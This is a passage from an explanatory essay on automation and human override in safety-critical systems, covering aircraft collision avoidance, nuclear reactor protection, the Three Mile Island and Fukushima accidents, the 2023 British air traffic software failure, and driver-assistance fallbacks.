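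The exception for danger is easy to defend, because a crew may know about terrain or a loss of engine power that TCAS has not taken into account. The visual exception is harder to defend. At Überlingen the visibility was good and the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but the BFU concluded that they could not reliably judge its height or path in the dark. A pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

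False data remain a problem, as they were on Qantas 72. If another aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, TCAS may direct a crew towards that aircraft. But a controller's radar display relies on the same reported altitude, so obeying the controller instead would not remove the risk. A crew with 35 seconds or less are also unlikely to discover the error.

### Compliance, automatic responses and ACAS X

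Crews may still hesitate because they are reluctant to leave a controller's clearance or fear questions from the FAA afterwards, according to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Unnecessary advisories may add to this hesitation. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident, explains that TCAS can issue one when an aircraft climbs quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another, even though the climbing aircraft is about to level off. Advisories are also frequent when pilots are deliberately keeping apart by sight. Pilots and controllers often regard both kinds as a nuisance.

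Some crews try to comply and get it wrong. Monitoring in Europe found many cases in which pilots heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it. TCAS II version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". These cases showed that the instruction was badly worded, but calculating a compliance rate would also require a count of the advisories that crews flew correctly.

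Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies resolution advisories automatically. It can eliminate pilots' reaction delays and mistakes in reading the display. It might not have saved the Tupolev, because just as the advisory sounded, the pilot took over pitch control from the autopilot to follow the controller's instruction. The crew would still have had to decide to let the automation fly.

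ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, is meant to produce fewer unnecessary alerts. It supplements transponder replies with the position and velocity that many aircraft now broadcast, and uses probabilistic models to estimate the threat. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20 per cent and cut alerts by 65 per cent. Those figures come from simulations based on real encounters, so they do not show whether crews would obey more often. Fewer nuisance alerts should probably make them more likely to.

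Engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB reported in January 2026. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit it before then. The FAA has stopped certifying new TCAS designs, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

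### Washington 2025: below the height for advisories

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was making a circling approach to Reagan National Airport. A US Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying along the Potomac on a helicopter route that passed close to the jet's approach path. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, and nobody survived.

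The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It gave a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory, because it withholds those below about 1,000 feet above the ground to avoid sudden manoeuvres where an aircraft has little room to descend. The airline's procedures prohibited pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had to find the helicopter by eye, at night, against the lights of the city. They saw it about one second before impact.

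The helicopter had no TCAS. Its crew had tablets with an application that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, but had not positively identified the jet. Poor radio reception kept the crew from learning that the jet was heading for a different runway. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* also lists a blocked radio transmission to the helicopter among the contributing factors.

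The controller was the remaining safeguard. As at Zurich, one person was doing work that two positions could have shared, handling both helicopters and airliners at a busy time. A conflict alert was active in the tower, but the controller did not issue a safety alert to either crew. The NTSB (2026) said in a presentation on air traffic control that a safety alert might have allowed the crews to avert the collision. The controller also never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, whose transmissions they could not hear because it was on another frequency.

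The NTSB faulted the controller and the helicopter crew, but its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and the agency's failure to review the route or act on earlier recommendations. The NTSB also blamed excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. This order is sound because the layout left little margin if either crew failed to see the other.

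Better equipment could have helped. The NTSB found that the current ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. In simulations of the accident, a version that issued resolution advisories at lower heights cut the risk of a collision by more than 90 per cent. Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft still under development, cut the risk of a near collision by more than half with the jet's TCAS unchanged, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026).

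Those results apply to this particular encounter. Lower limits would also bring more advisories on ordinary approaches, and pilots would have to obey them close to the ground, where an unnecessary manoeuvre could be dangerous. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits for ACAS X and to require them only if they proved safe. The FAA had already removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts in March 2025, a change that does not depend on a pilot spotting another aircraft or a controller responding to an alert.

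## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown first, human judgement after

Nuclear designers try to give operators at least half an hour before safety depends on them, compared with the five seconds or so that pilots have to start following a TCAS advisory. They do this by building equipment that shuts the reactor down and cools it automatically. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators severely damaged the core by cutting back emergency cooling that was working correctly. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems and most of the instruments, and the operators had no procedure for what they faced.

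### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits, and stops the chain reaction when any measurement reaches its limit. Engineers call this a trip or scram. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual, describes a design with four separate channels, each with its own sensors. If the same measurement reaches its limit in any two channels, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnets holding the control rods, releasing the rods to shut down the reactor. A low-pressure reading in one channel and a high-power reading in another would not cause a trip.

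The manual explains why there are four channels. A single channel may miss a real danger. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, a false reading in one causes a needless shutdown. With three channels, two of which must agree to trip the reactor, the system can tolerate one channel missing a danger or giving a false reading. But testing is awkward, because staff put the channel under test into its tripped state, and either of the others can then shut the reactor down alone. With four channels, staff can bypass one for testing and the other three still form a two-out-of-three system.

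To see how much the voting helps, suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One vote out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two votes out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
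| Two votes out of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The system also trips the reactor if it loses its own power, just as a railway track circuit turns a signal red when a wire breaks. The trip for excessive power is normally set 10 percentage points above the current power level. Operators must press buttons to raise this limit as they increase power, but it drops automatically when power falls.

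After a trip, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, at first several per cent of full power. This is enough to melt the core if the water around it boils away. Other automatic systems therefore inject water or carry heat away, and the reactor stays safe only while that cooling continues.

### The thirty-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and that nobody should need to intervene for roughly the first 30 minutes. ONR's reason is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what has happened.

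ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It is meant to make designers provide big enough systems, such as a tank with enough water that nobody has to refill it early on. The European regulators' association, WENRA, also uses 30 minutes but counts from the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operators are alerted. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant.

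ONR's guide includes a timeline for checking whether operators could act soon enough. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, and a backup pump must be running by minute 50 to keep the fuel covered. Analysts estimate that the operators need 12 minutes to understand the problem and choose the pump, so they could be ready at minute 13. But the designers are not allowed to count on them until minute 31. If starting the pump takes eight minutes, it will be running by minute 39, with 11 minutes to spare.

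Now suppose someone has to walk to a valve and open it by hand, which takes 25 minutes. A realistic estimate has the valve open at minute 38, but the design calculation gives minute 56, which is too late. The designers would have to enlarge the water supply, automate the valve or make a special case for relying on earlier action. For such a case, ONR expects an unmistakable alarm, a simple action, confirmation that it has worked, and regular training. The 30 minutes are a minimum, so if diagnosis took 40 minutes, the analysts would have to use 40.

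Operators may still act during the first half hour. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to disable a system that is responding correctly while its trigger signal persists. The half-hour rule covers the accidents that a plant is designed to withstand. For more severe accidents, analysts use realistic times. ONR advises considerable caution about any claim that operators will act early in these accidents, because their only experience of them will come from exercises and limited simulators.

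### Software faults and manual backup

The figures for two votes out of four hold only if the channels fail independently. Four computers running the same program may all fail at once because of the same fault, and adding a fifth would hardly help. If a software fault disabled every channel in one out of 10,000 demands, it would be about 25 times as likely to prevent a trip as the independent channel failures in the example.

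Under a draft review plan from NRC (2015), the regulator's review of a trip system therefore covers software and firmware as well as hardware, from the sensors to the devices that act on the signal. Since 1993, US policy has also called for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the protection computers and differ from them in design. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes four automatic divisions and two divisions of manual scram controls for the reactors proposed as units 3 and 4 of the South Texas Project.

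A manual backup lets operators act after a software failure, but it also makes them responsible for the early response that the 30-minute rule is meant to spare them. It can work for a scram, where the action is one simple command and the operators can see whether the rods have gone in. For a fast loss of coolant, an independent automatic system is the better backup, because operators relying on a manual one would have to recognise both the leak and the failure of the automatic response.

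### Three Mile Island: stopping the right response

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, but failed to close when the pressure fell. Reactor coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency injection system started automatically, but within about five minutes the operators had cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the injection system alone, even with the valve stuck open.

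The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system to control its pressure. The tank normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. Their training had taught them to keep the level within limits and to avoid "going solid", which means filling the tank completely and losing the cushion. The level was rising, so they thought the system had too much water. In fact, the core was running short. As the pressure fell, water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water into the pressurizer.

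The instruments made this hard to see. A panel light indicated that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The control room displayed pressure and temperature, but no instrument directly indicated that the combination meant boiling. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

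Training had not prepared the operators for the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, and the simulator they had used could not show this pattern. Their programme met the federal standard, and candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations, so better marks on the same tests would not have helped. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve in the same line.

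Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that inappropriate operator action had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but thought this did not explain why the operators were confused. It called such an accident "eventually inevitable", given the state of the training, procedures and control room.

The commission had good evidence for that view. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and interfered with the injection. They closed the second valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, so the mistake did no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in writing that the same error at full power could uncover the core, and urged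 the company to send operators clear instructions. It had still not done so when the accident happened thirteen months later. Crews at two plants had misread the same indication in the same way, so the error looks much more like a product of their training than a personal failing.

The accident was foreseeable. A 1974 federal study had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the regulator concentrated on, and could do as much damage. But "inevitable" may still be too strong, since another crew might have noticed the stuck valve sooner.

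The 30-minute rule addresses only part of this. A ban on disabling a correctly working safety system would have applied when the operators cut the flow, within minutes of the start. But they and their supervisors then failed to find the leak for more than two hours, far longer than the rule's 30 minutes. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one.

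### From event-based to symptom-based procedures

Before Three Mile Island, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Operators worked out what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and followed the procedure for that event. If they misidentified the event, they followed the wrong procedure or none. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know they were losing coolant, so they might not have used even a perfect procedure for it.

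In the years after the accident, US plants changed to symptom-based procedures. These start from measured conditions, such as whether water covers the core and whether heat is leaving it, and tell operators how to correct a problem before they know its cause.

To avoid the mistake made at Three Mile Island, the useful measurement is how far the coolant is below its boiling point. At a pressure of 155 bar, water boils at about 345°C, so coolant at 286°C has a margin of 59 degrees. If the pressure drops to 70 bar, the boiling point falls to about 286°C and the margin is gone. A symptom-based procedure can require operators to keep injecting water until they have restored a set margin. They don't need to know which valve has stuck, and a rising pressurizer level alone would not be a reason to stop.

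Procedures based on pressure and water level remove a difficult diagnosis from the most stressful part of an accident. They also make the operators dependent on their instruments, because operators who can read neither value cannot follow the procedures.

### Fukushima Daiichi: no power and no readings

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The site lost its outside power supply, and emergency diesel generators started. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the Japanese government's inquiry, reports that the crews and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), expected to bring the reactors to a cold, stable condition by following normal procedures.

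The tsunami flooded the generators and switchboards. Unit 1 lost all alternating current at about 15:37 and unit 2 at about 15:41. Both also lost the direct current from their batteries, which powered the instruments and valve controls. The lights in their shared control room gradually went out and the alarms fell silent. By 15:50 the operators could not read the water level in either reactor.

The crew read the emergency procedures by torchlight. They had event-based, symptom-based and severe-accident procedures, but none dealt with a complete loss of power. The severe-accident procedures covered only accidents that began inside the plant, and were written for operators who could read the gauges and work the control panel. The crew had to estimate the state of the reactors from whatever information they could get and decide for themselves how to respond.

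### The isolation condenser at unit 1

The most important uncertainty was about unit 1's isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of cool water, condenses and flows back. Once its valves are open, the system needs no pump, and the tank holds enough water for about six hours. The condenser had started automatically after the earthquake, but it cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. Following their procedure, the crew stopped it and then opened and closed one valve to control the pressure. When the power failed, they could not remember whether they had left that valve open or closed. Pressure records suggest it was closed.

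A second problem was hidden in the design of the circuit that detected broken condenser pipes. A broken pipe could release radioactive steam, so the circuit would close four valves in each of the condenser's two loops if it detected a break. It would also close them if it lost power. This was a safe response to a burst pipe, but it cut off the cooling of a reactor whose pipes were probably intact. The trip system can shut the reactor down whenever it loses power because stopping the chain reaction is safe in nearly any circumstances, but closing the condenser's valves was safe only if another cooling system was available.

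Nobody in the control room, the site's emergency centre or TEPCO's headquarters thought of this in the first hours. At 16:42 the water gauge for unit 1 briefly worked again, and the operators wrote its readings on the panel beside it. The readings showed the level falling, and at about 17:15 engineers calculated that it would reach the top of the fuel in an hour. According to the inquiry, staff at both emergency centres could by then have recognised that the condenser was not cooling the reactor adequately, whatever they had believed about its valves. They were dealing with information from six units and did not draw that conclusion.

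The operators tried to check the tank itself. At about 17:50, radiation at the reactor building's doors sent their meter off its scale, and they turned back without reaching the tank. They now had two pieces of evidence, the radiation and the falling level. None of them had ever used the condenser. Some had heard from older colleagues that it roared and blew steam from two vents in the wall when it was working, but nobody went to look at the vents.

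At 18:18 two indicator lamps came back on, showing that two valves were closed. The crew now suspected that the power failure had closed them, and opened both from the panel. According to TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*, the operator confirmed that steam was coming out. According to the inquiry, however, the crew could not see the vents from where they stood, only a little steam above the building, which soon stopped. They feared that the tank was nearly empty and that a pipe might burst, so at 18:25 they closed one of the valves again. At about 21:30, after checking that the tank should last for several hours, they reopened it.

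In fact, the tank was still 65 per cent full seven months later, compared with a normal level of about 80 per cent, so the condenser can have removed little heat after the tsunami. The inquiry suspects that two valves inside the containment had almost closed before their power failed, and nobody could open them from the control room. It concluded that the crew's later attempts to use the condenser probably had very little effect on the reactor's fate. The misunderstanding mattered more because people who thought the condenser might be working had less reason to hurry to get water into the reactor another way.

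### Improvised measurements and cooling

Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, prioritised restoring the gauges because he thought nobody could control the reactors without knowing their water level and pressure. The site had no spare batteries for this, so staff collected four 6-volt batteries from contractors' offices and took two 12-volt batteries out of coaches to power the water gauges.

At unit 3, by contrast, the direct-current supply survived, so the crew could read the gauges and start a steam-driven cooling system by hand at 16:03. They switched off unnecessary equipment to make the batteries last. These operators worked for the same company and faced the same disaster as the others, which suggests that the difference in the first hours lay largely in the information and controls available. This advantage gained time but did not save the reactor. TEPCO reports that units 1 to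 3 eventually lost all the water injection systems it had expected to use in an accident. Staff turned to fire engines, which could inject water only if someone first lowered the reactor pressure by opening relief valves. The valves needed temporary batteries too, and attempts to keep them open sometimes failed.

On the evening of 12 March, workers were pumping seawater into unit 1 when a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop, because the government had not yet given its approval. TEPCO's headquarters supported the instruction. Yoshida privately told the man in charge of the pumping to continue, then announced over the videoconference that it should stop.

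His judgement about the reactor was sound. It needed water, seawater was the only adequate supply ready, and the instruction to stop did not rest on better information about the plant. Seawater would ruin the reactor, but by then that was a small loss. The deception is harder to defend as a general practice, because headquarters could have made other decisions in the belief that the pumping had stopped. An openly recognised power to refuse would have avoided that risk, and US reactor licences have a clause that lets staff depart from licence conditions in an emergency.

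### When operators should be free to act

Taken alone, Three Mile Island is a reason to keep operators away from a working safety system, while Fukushima is a reason to give them every possible means of intervening. These lessons are easier to reconcile if the rules separate actions that remove cooling from actions that add or restore it. The operators at Three Mile Island did great harm by reducing the flow of water, whereas Yoshida's staff at Fukushima were trying to keep water flowing after the planned systems had failed. ONR makes much the same distinction when it lets operators start safety systems at any time but does not want them to disable one that is responding correctly.

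Telling the operators at Three Mile Island not to interfere with a correct response would have changed nothing, because they believed that more water was dangerous and so thought the response was wrong. They needed either a physical lock on the injection controls or a condition they could check, such as the boiling margin. A lock is the stronger safeguard against a mistaken crew. But at Fukushima, the signal that closed the condenser valves came from a circuit that had lost power, and a lock that held as long as the signal lasted would have kept the crew from reopening the valves.

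Preventing operators from stopping emergency injection during the first half hour seems justified, because too much water is usually less dangerous than too little and operators are most confused then. But they should be able to reopen a valve that isolates a cooling system, after checking for a broken pipe, if it may have closed only because power was lost.

Operators also need to know whether a safety system has worked. ONR expects a clear and direct indication of this wherever safety depends on early action. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, and the lamps at Fukushima went out when the power failed. The President's Commission thought that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room could have made the 1979 accident significantly easier to manage. With a protected battery supply for the water gauge and valve indicators,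 the crew at Fukushima would have seen within minutes that unit 1 had lost its cooling, though they would still have needed some way to get water into it.

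## The 2023 British air traffic failure: software stops rather than pass on inconsistent data

A shared software fault of the kind that nuclear regulators guard against occurred on 28 August 2023 at Swanwick in southern England, one of two centres from which the company NATS controls aircraft over the United Kingdom. A system that processed flight plans and its backup both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Their designers had deliberately programmed them to halt if they could not interpret a route, so that controllers would not receive false data. The failure caused no safety incidents, but more than 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed.

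### What the system did and why it could halt

A flight plan gives an aircraft's type and speed, and its route as a series of waypoints and airways. Eurocontrol converts each plan for European airspace to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. In Britain, a message switch passes it to FPRSA-R, a system that finds the part of the route in UK airspace and translates it for the older computer that sends flight data to controllers' workstations. FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour.

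Controllers use these data to identify aircraft and see where they are going and at what height. Other NATS software uses them to predict conflicts. FPRSA-R therefore checks its own results for consistency. The check can find some errors without the true route for comparison, because certain results, such as an aircraft leaving the country before it arrives, are impossible on any route. When such an error prevented it from continuing, FPRSA-R disconnected itself, set off an alarm and waited for an engineer.

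The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives NATS's reasons for halting the whole system instead of setting one plan aside. The error kept the software from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, so the software could not send the plan to staff. It also could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, added that the system must not lose messages, because later messages amend earlier ones and may make no sense without them.

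### One valid plan and two waypoints called DVL

The plan that stopped the system complied fully with international rules. FPRSA-R found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for an exit point. It searched the longer route that Eurocontrol had produced, but would accept only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It tried three:

1. SITET was one of the waypoints Eurocontrol had added, so the software correctly rejected it.
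2. ETRAT was not in the original plan either, and the software rejected that too.
3. DVL, the code for Deauville in France, did appear in the original plan, so the software accepted it.

But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. FPRSA-R therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry, and halted.

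More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, so a duplicate alone was not enough to cause the failure. NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide. For example, the two duplicates had to lie on either side of UK airspace, and the airline's plan had to omit the true exit point. The flight had operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day and had never met all six conditions.

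NATS had foreseen part of the problem. Its design document specified how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed that step when writing the code. Testers ran large volumes of past and simulated flight plans through the system and examined the results, but none of those plans exposed the omission.

### Why the backup stopped too

The primary and backup systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, which protects against a power cut or a broken component. NATS and the manufacturer said the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware and connection failures. But both systems ran the same software, so when the primary stopped, the backup took over, received the same flight plan, made the same search and halted too.

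A second copy of a program will fail on every plan that the first copy fails on. If two different programs each failed on one plan in 15 million, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same plan only once in 225 trillion plans. In practice, the gain from using a different program would be smaller, because two teams working from the same specification may make the same mistake. Here, though, the instruction was in the design document and the first team overlooked it, so a second team would have had a fair chance of including it.

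Backup software that differs from the primary's is expensive to develop, integrate and test. NATS uses it in its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic service that used it for flight plans. A cheaper remedy would have been to start the backup on the next plan in the queue and leave the one that had stopped the primary for staff to examine. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have ruled out giving the backup a plan that had already stopped the primary.

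### Stored data, manual entry and traffic limits

The computer that supplies controllers' workstations stores flight data for the next four hours. This let controllers keep working, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their speed, height or departure time. Staff had to enter those changes and any new plans by hand. NATS found that some of its staff expected to limit traffic only near the end of the four hours, while the operations staff knew they would have to act much sooner. After about two hours, they asked Eurocontrol to limit traffic.

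Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour manually, compared with 800 an hour for FPRSA-R. Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, but all the incoming messages came out of a single printer, in a format that staff had to translate as they typed. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make small amendments.

NATS also could not hold back every flight. Its limits applied only to departures from airports in Europe, so aircraft already in the air or coming from farther away would still arrive. Staff gave priority to aircraft about to enter UK airspace. They set limits for the whole country because they thought separate local limits would be too hard to monitor. They also exempted individual flights when controllers could manage them, which allowed 365 more flights to operate than the limits permitted.

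The limits tightened while engineers were still looking for the fault:

| Time | Search for the fault | Traffic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems halt | None |
| 08:59 | On-site engineer tries to restart the software | None |
| 09:06 | On-call specialist starts helping remotely | None |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come to Swanwick | None |
| 11:00 | On-site work continues | 360 flights an hour |
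| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | 360 |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert | 360 |
| 12:30 | Full restarts have failed | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer has the bad message isolated | 60 |
| 13:00 | Work on restoring the system continues | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | System working | NATS starts easing the limits |
| 18:03 | System working | None |

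### Why it took more than four hours to find one message

The message switch removes a plan from its queue only when FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R had halted before acknowledging this one, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R halted again. Restarting was harmless, unlike the restart of the trains at Urda.

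Staff had set up a second queue to hold back new messages, as their procedure suggested, but this did not stop the plan already waiting in the first queue. They believed that no data were reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complex faults inside the system. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and this system did, with an immediate alarm. But its log did not identify the plan that had caused the halt, so the engineers did not know why it had stopped.

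The engineers also asked for help one level at a time. NATS has four levels of engineering support, from on-site generalists to the manufacturer. The engineers followed the procedure, which did not tell them to call the next level while the previous one was still working. Because 28 August was a public holiday, the second-level specialist was on call at home, and the drive to Swanwick took about an hour and a half. People on the incident calls suggested contacting the design expert or the manufacturer, but the team stayed focused on the technical details and acted on the suggestion later. The manufacturer found a remedy about 20 minutes after joining.

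NATS calculates that without the specialist's journey, the remedy would have come at about 11:23, too late to change the decision to limit traffic. That estimate still assumes that the calls were made strictly one after another. Automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after NATS brought in the manufacturer. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 10:12, when its own first attempts had failed, and the work had taken just as long, the system would have been restored at noon. The first limit would probably still have been necessary, but not the cuts to 60 and then 30 flights an hour. The noon estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer eliminate several possible causes.

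### Was it right to halt?

Controllers kept aircraft safely apart throughout. NATS examined radar records, flight data and safety reports and found no safety event that day caused by the failure. The software could stop safely partly because much of the traffic could wait on the ground, and the stored data gave staff time to arrange that.

The failure harmed people who had no say in the decision. According to estimates in the Civil Aviation Authority review, cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. Some passengers could not reach medication packed in their suitcases, and some did not complete their rearranged journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million,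 so it had little financial reason to prepare for such a failure.

NATS had good reason to keep the bad route from controllers, but a much weaker case for stopping every other plan as well. In June 2024, after the panel had finished its main report, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software. That version would have sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued with the rest, showing that this was technically possible. It had a separate check for nonsensical results, which NATS had not known about and which the manufacturer left out when it largely rewrote the software in 2021.

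The discovery also weakens NATS's point that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem occurring. Some of those plans were processed by the 2018 version, which would not have halted, so the 2021 version has a shorter record.

NATS's worry that many plans might be corrupt is reasonable, but a system could set aside the first bad plan and halt only if several more failed within a short time. FPRSA-R normally delivers data four hours before a controller needs them, and staff can enter 60 plans an hour across seven terminals, or about seven minutes per plan, so they would usually have had time to enter one flight by hand. They would also have to hold any later amendments to that plan.

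Halting automatic processing also creates a safety risk, because staff must then enter data by hand. NATS told the panel that manual entry on a large scale would produce more errors than NATS could accept. The halt therefore keeps false data from controllers only if traffic is cut enough for staff to enter the remaining data accurately.

### Isolation, staffing and escalation

The panel discussed the design with NATS at length and still concluded that it should have done more to contain data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining them. The review presents this as a finding but doesn't include it in its 34 numbered recommendations. In the closest recommendations, the panel asks NATS to review how it assures itself that software works as specified, and to explain which of its systems use different software in their backups.

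Nine days after the failure, NATS (2023) announced a solution to prevent any recurrence, which at that stage consisted of message filters and engineering procedures. A software correction followed on 19 September. These measures dealt with the known fault, but another unforeseen error might still halt both systems. The Civil Aviation Authority later told the panel that it would work with NATS to keep FPRSA-R running when it encountered errors nobody had specified, which would be a more useful change than the software correction.

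The panel recommended matching the number and skill of on-site engineers to air traffic demand. NATS had based its rosters on planned engineering work, so the specialist was at home on one of the busiest travel days of the year. NATS estimated that having second-level engineers at both centres around the clock would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It also doubted that these engineers could maintain their expertise, because they acquire it by working on projects. The panel accepted that round-the-clock cover might not be justified all year but saw a case for it in summer and at other busy times.

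Manual entry would be harder to expand. NATS said it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80 per cent of FPRSA-R's capacity during the seven busiest months. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified this, and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would delay traffic limits or make them less severe. Five years of the extra staff would cost about £54 million, less than this one failure, so on cost alone the decision is closer than it looks. But the staff would still make mistakes, and isolating bad plans would probably prevent more disruption for less money.

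The panel attributed the delay partly to late calls to the design expert and the manufacturer, and to the lack of one person in charge of the whole incident. None of its numbered recommendations deals with technical escalation, but NATS's own investigation recommended setting times or other criteria for calling a manufacturer, keeping all the suppliers' emergency contacts in one document, and considering a single incident manager. NATS also warned that calling manufacturers too readily could distract its engineers and leave them with less experience of solving faults themselves. For critical systems, a fixed time limit for calling the manufacturer is worth that risk, because engineers absorbed in a fault are badly placed to judge when they need help.

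## Driverless cars: fallback drivers, remote staff and automatic stops

NATS could let its flight-plan software halt because most of the affected aircraft could wait on the ground. A car that stops itself is still on the road, where it may block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over automatically. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

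### Who takes over when the car cannot continue

Automated cars have three main fallback arrangements. In cars with Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Other systems let drivers look away but require them to take over when the car issues a takeover request. In a driverless taxi, nobody on board has to drive. The car must be able to stop by itself, and remote staff can advise it.

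Each system has an operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. At the edge of that domain, or after a fault, a car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping to reduce the danger. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the stopped car may still pose more risk than people would accept.

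Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, think people should have less authority to take control the longer the automation has been driving, because their attention and skill fade. They also ask whether a car that is driving properly should hand control to an impaired driver who wants it. A takeover request raises the opposite problem, because the car may hand the whole task to someone who last drove an hour ago.

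### The supervising driver: two BlueCruise crashes

In March 2026 the NTSB reported its findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise. Skores describes both in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. On 24 February 2024 one car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. A navigation system had probably distracted the Ford's driver. On 3 March another Mach-E, which was speeding on a motorway in Philadelphia, hit two stationary vehicles and killed both drivers. The Mach-E's driver was intoxicated and using a phone.

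Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. The driver monitoring, which is supposed to detect distraction, missed glances away from the road. At 110 km/h a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, so a short lapse can use up the distance needed to stop.

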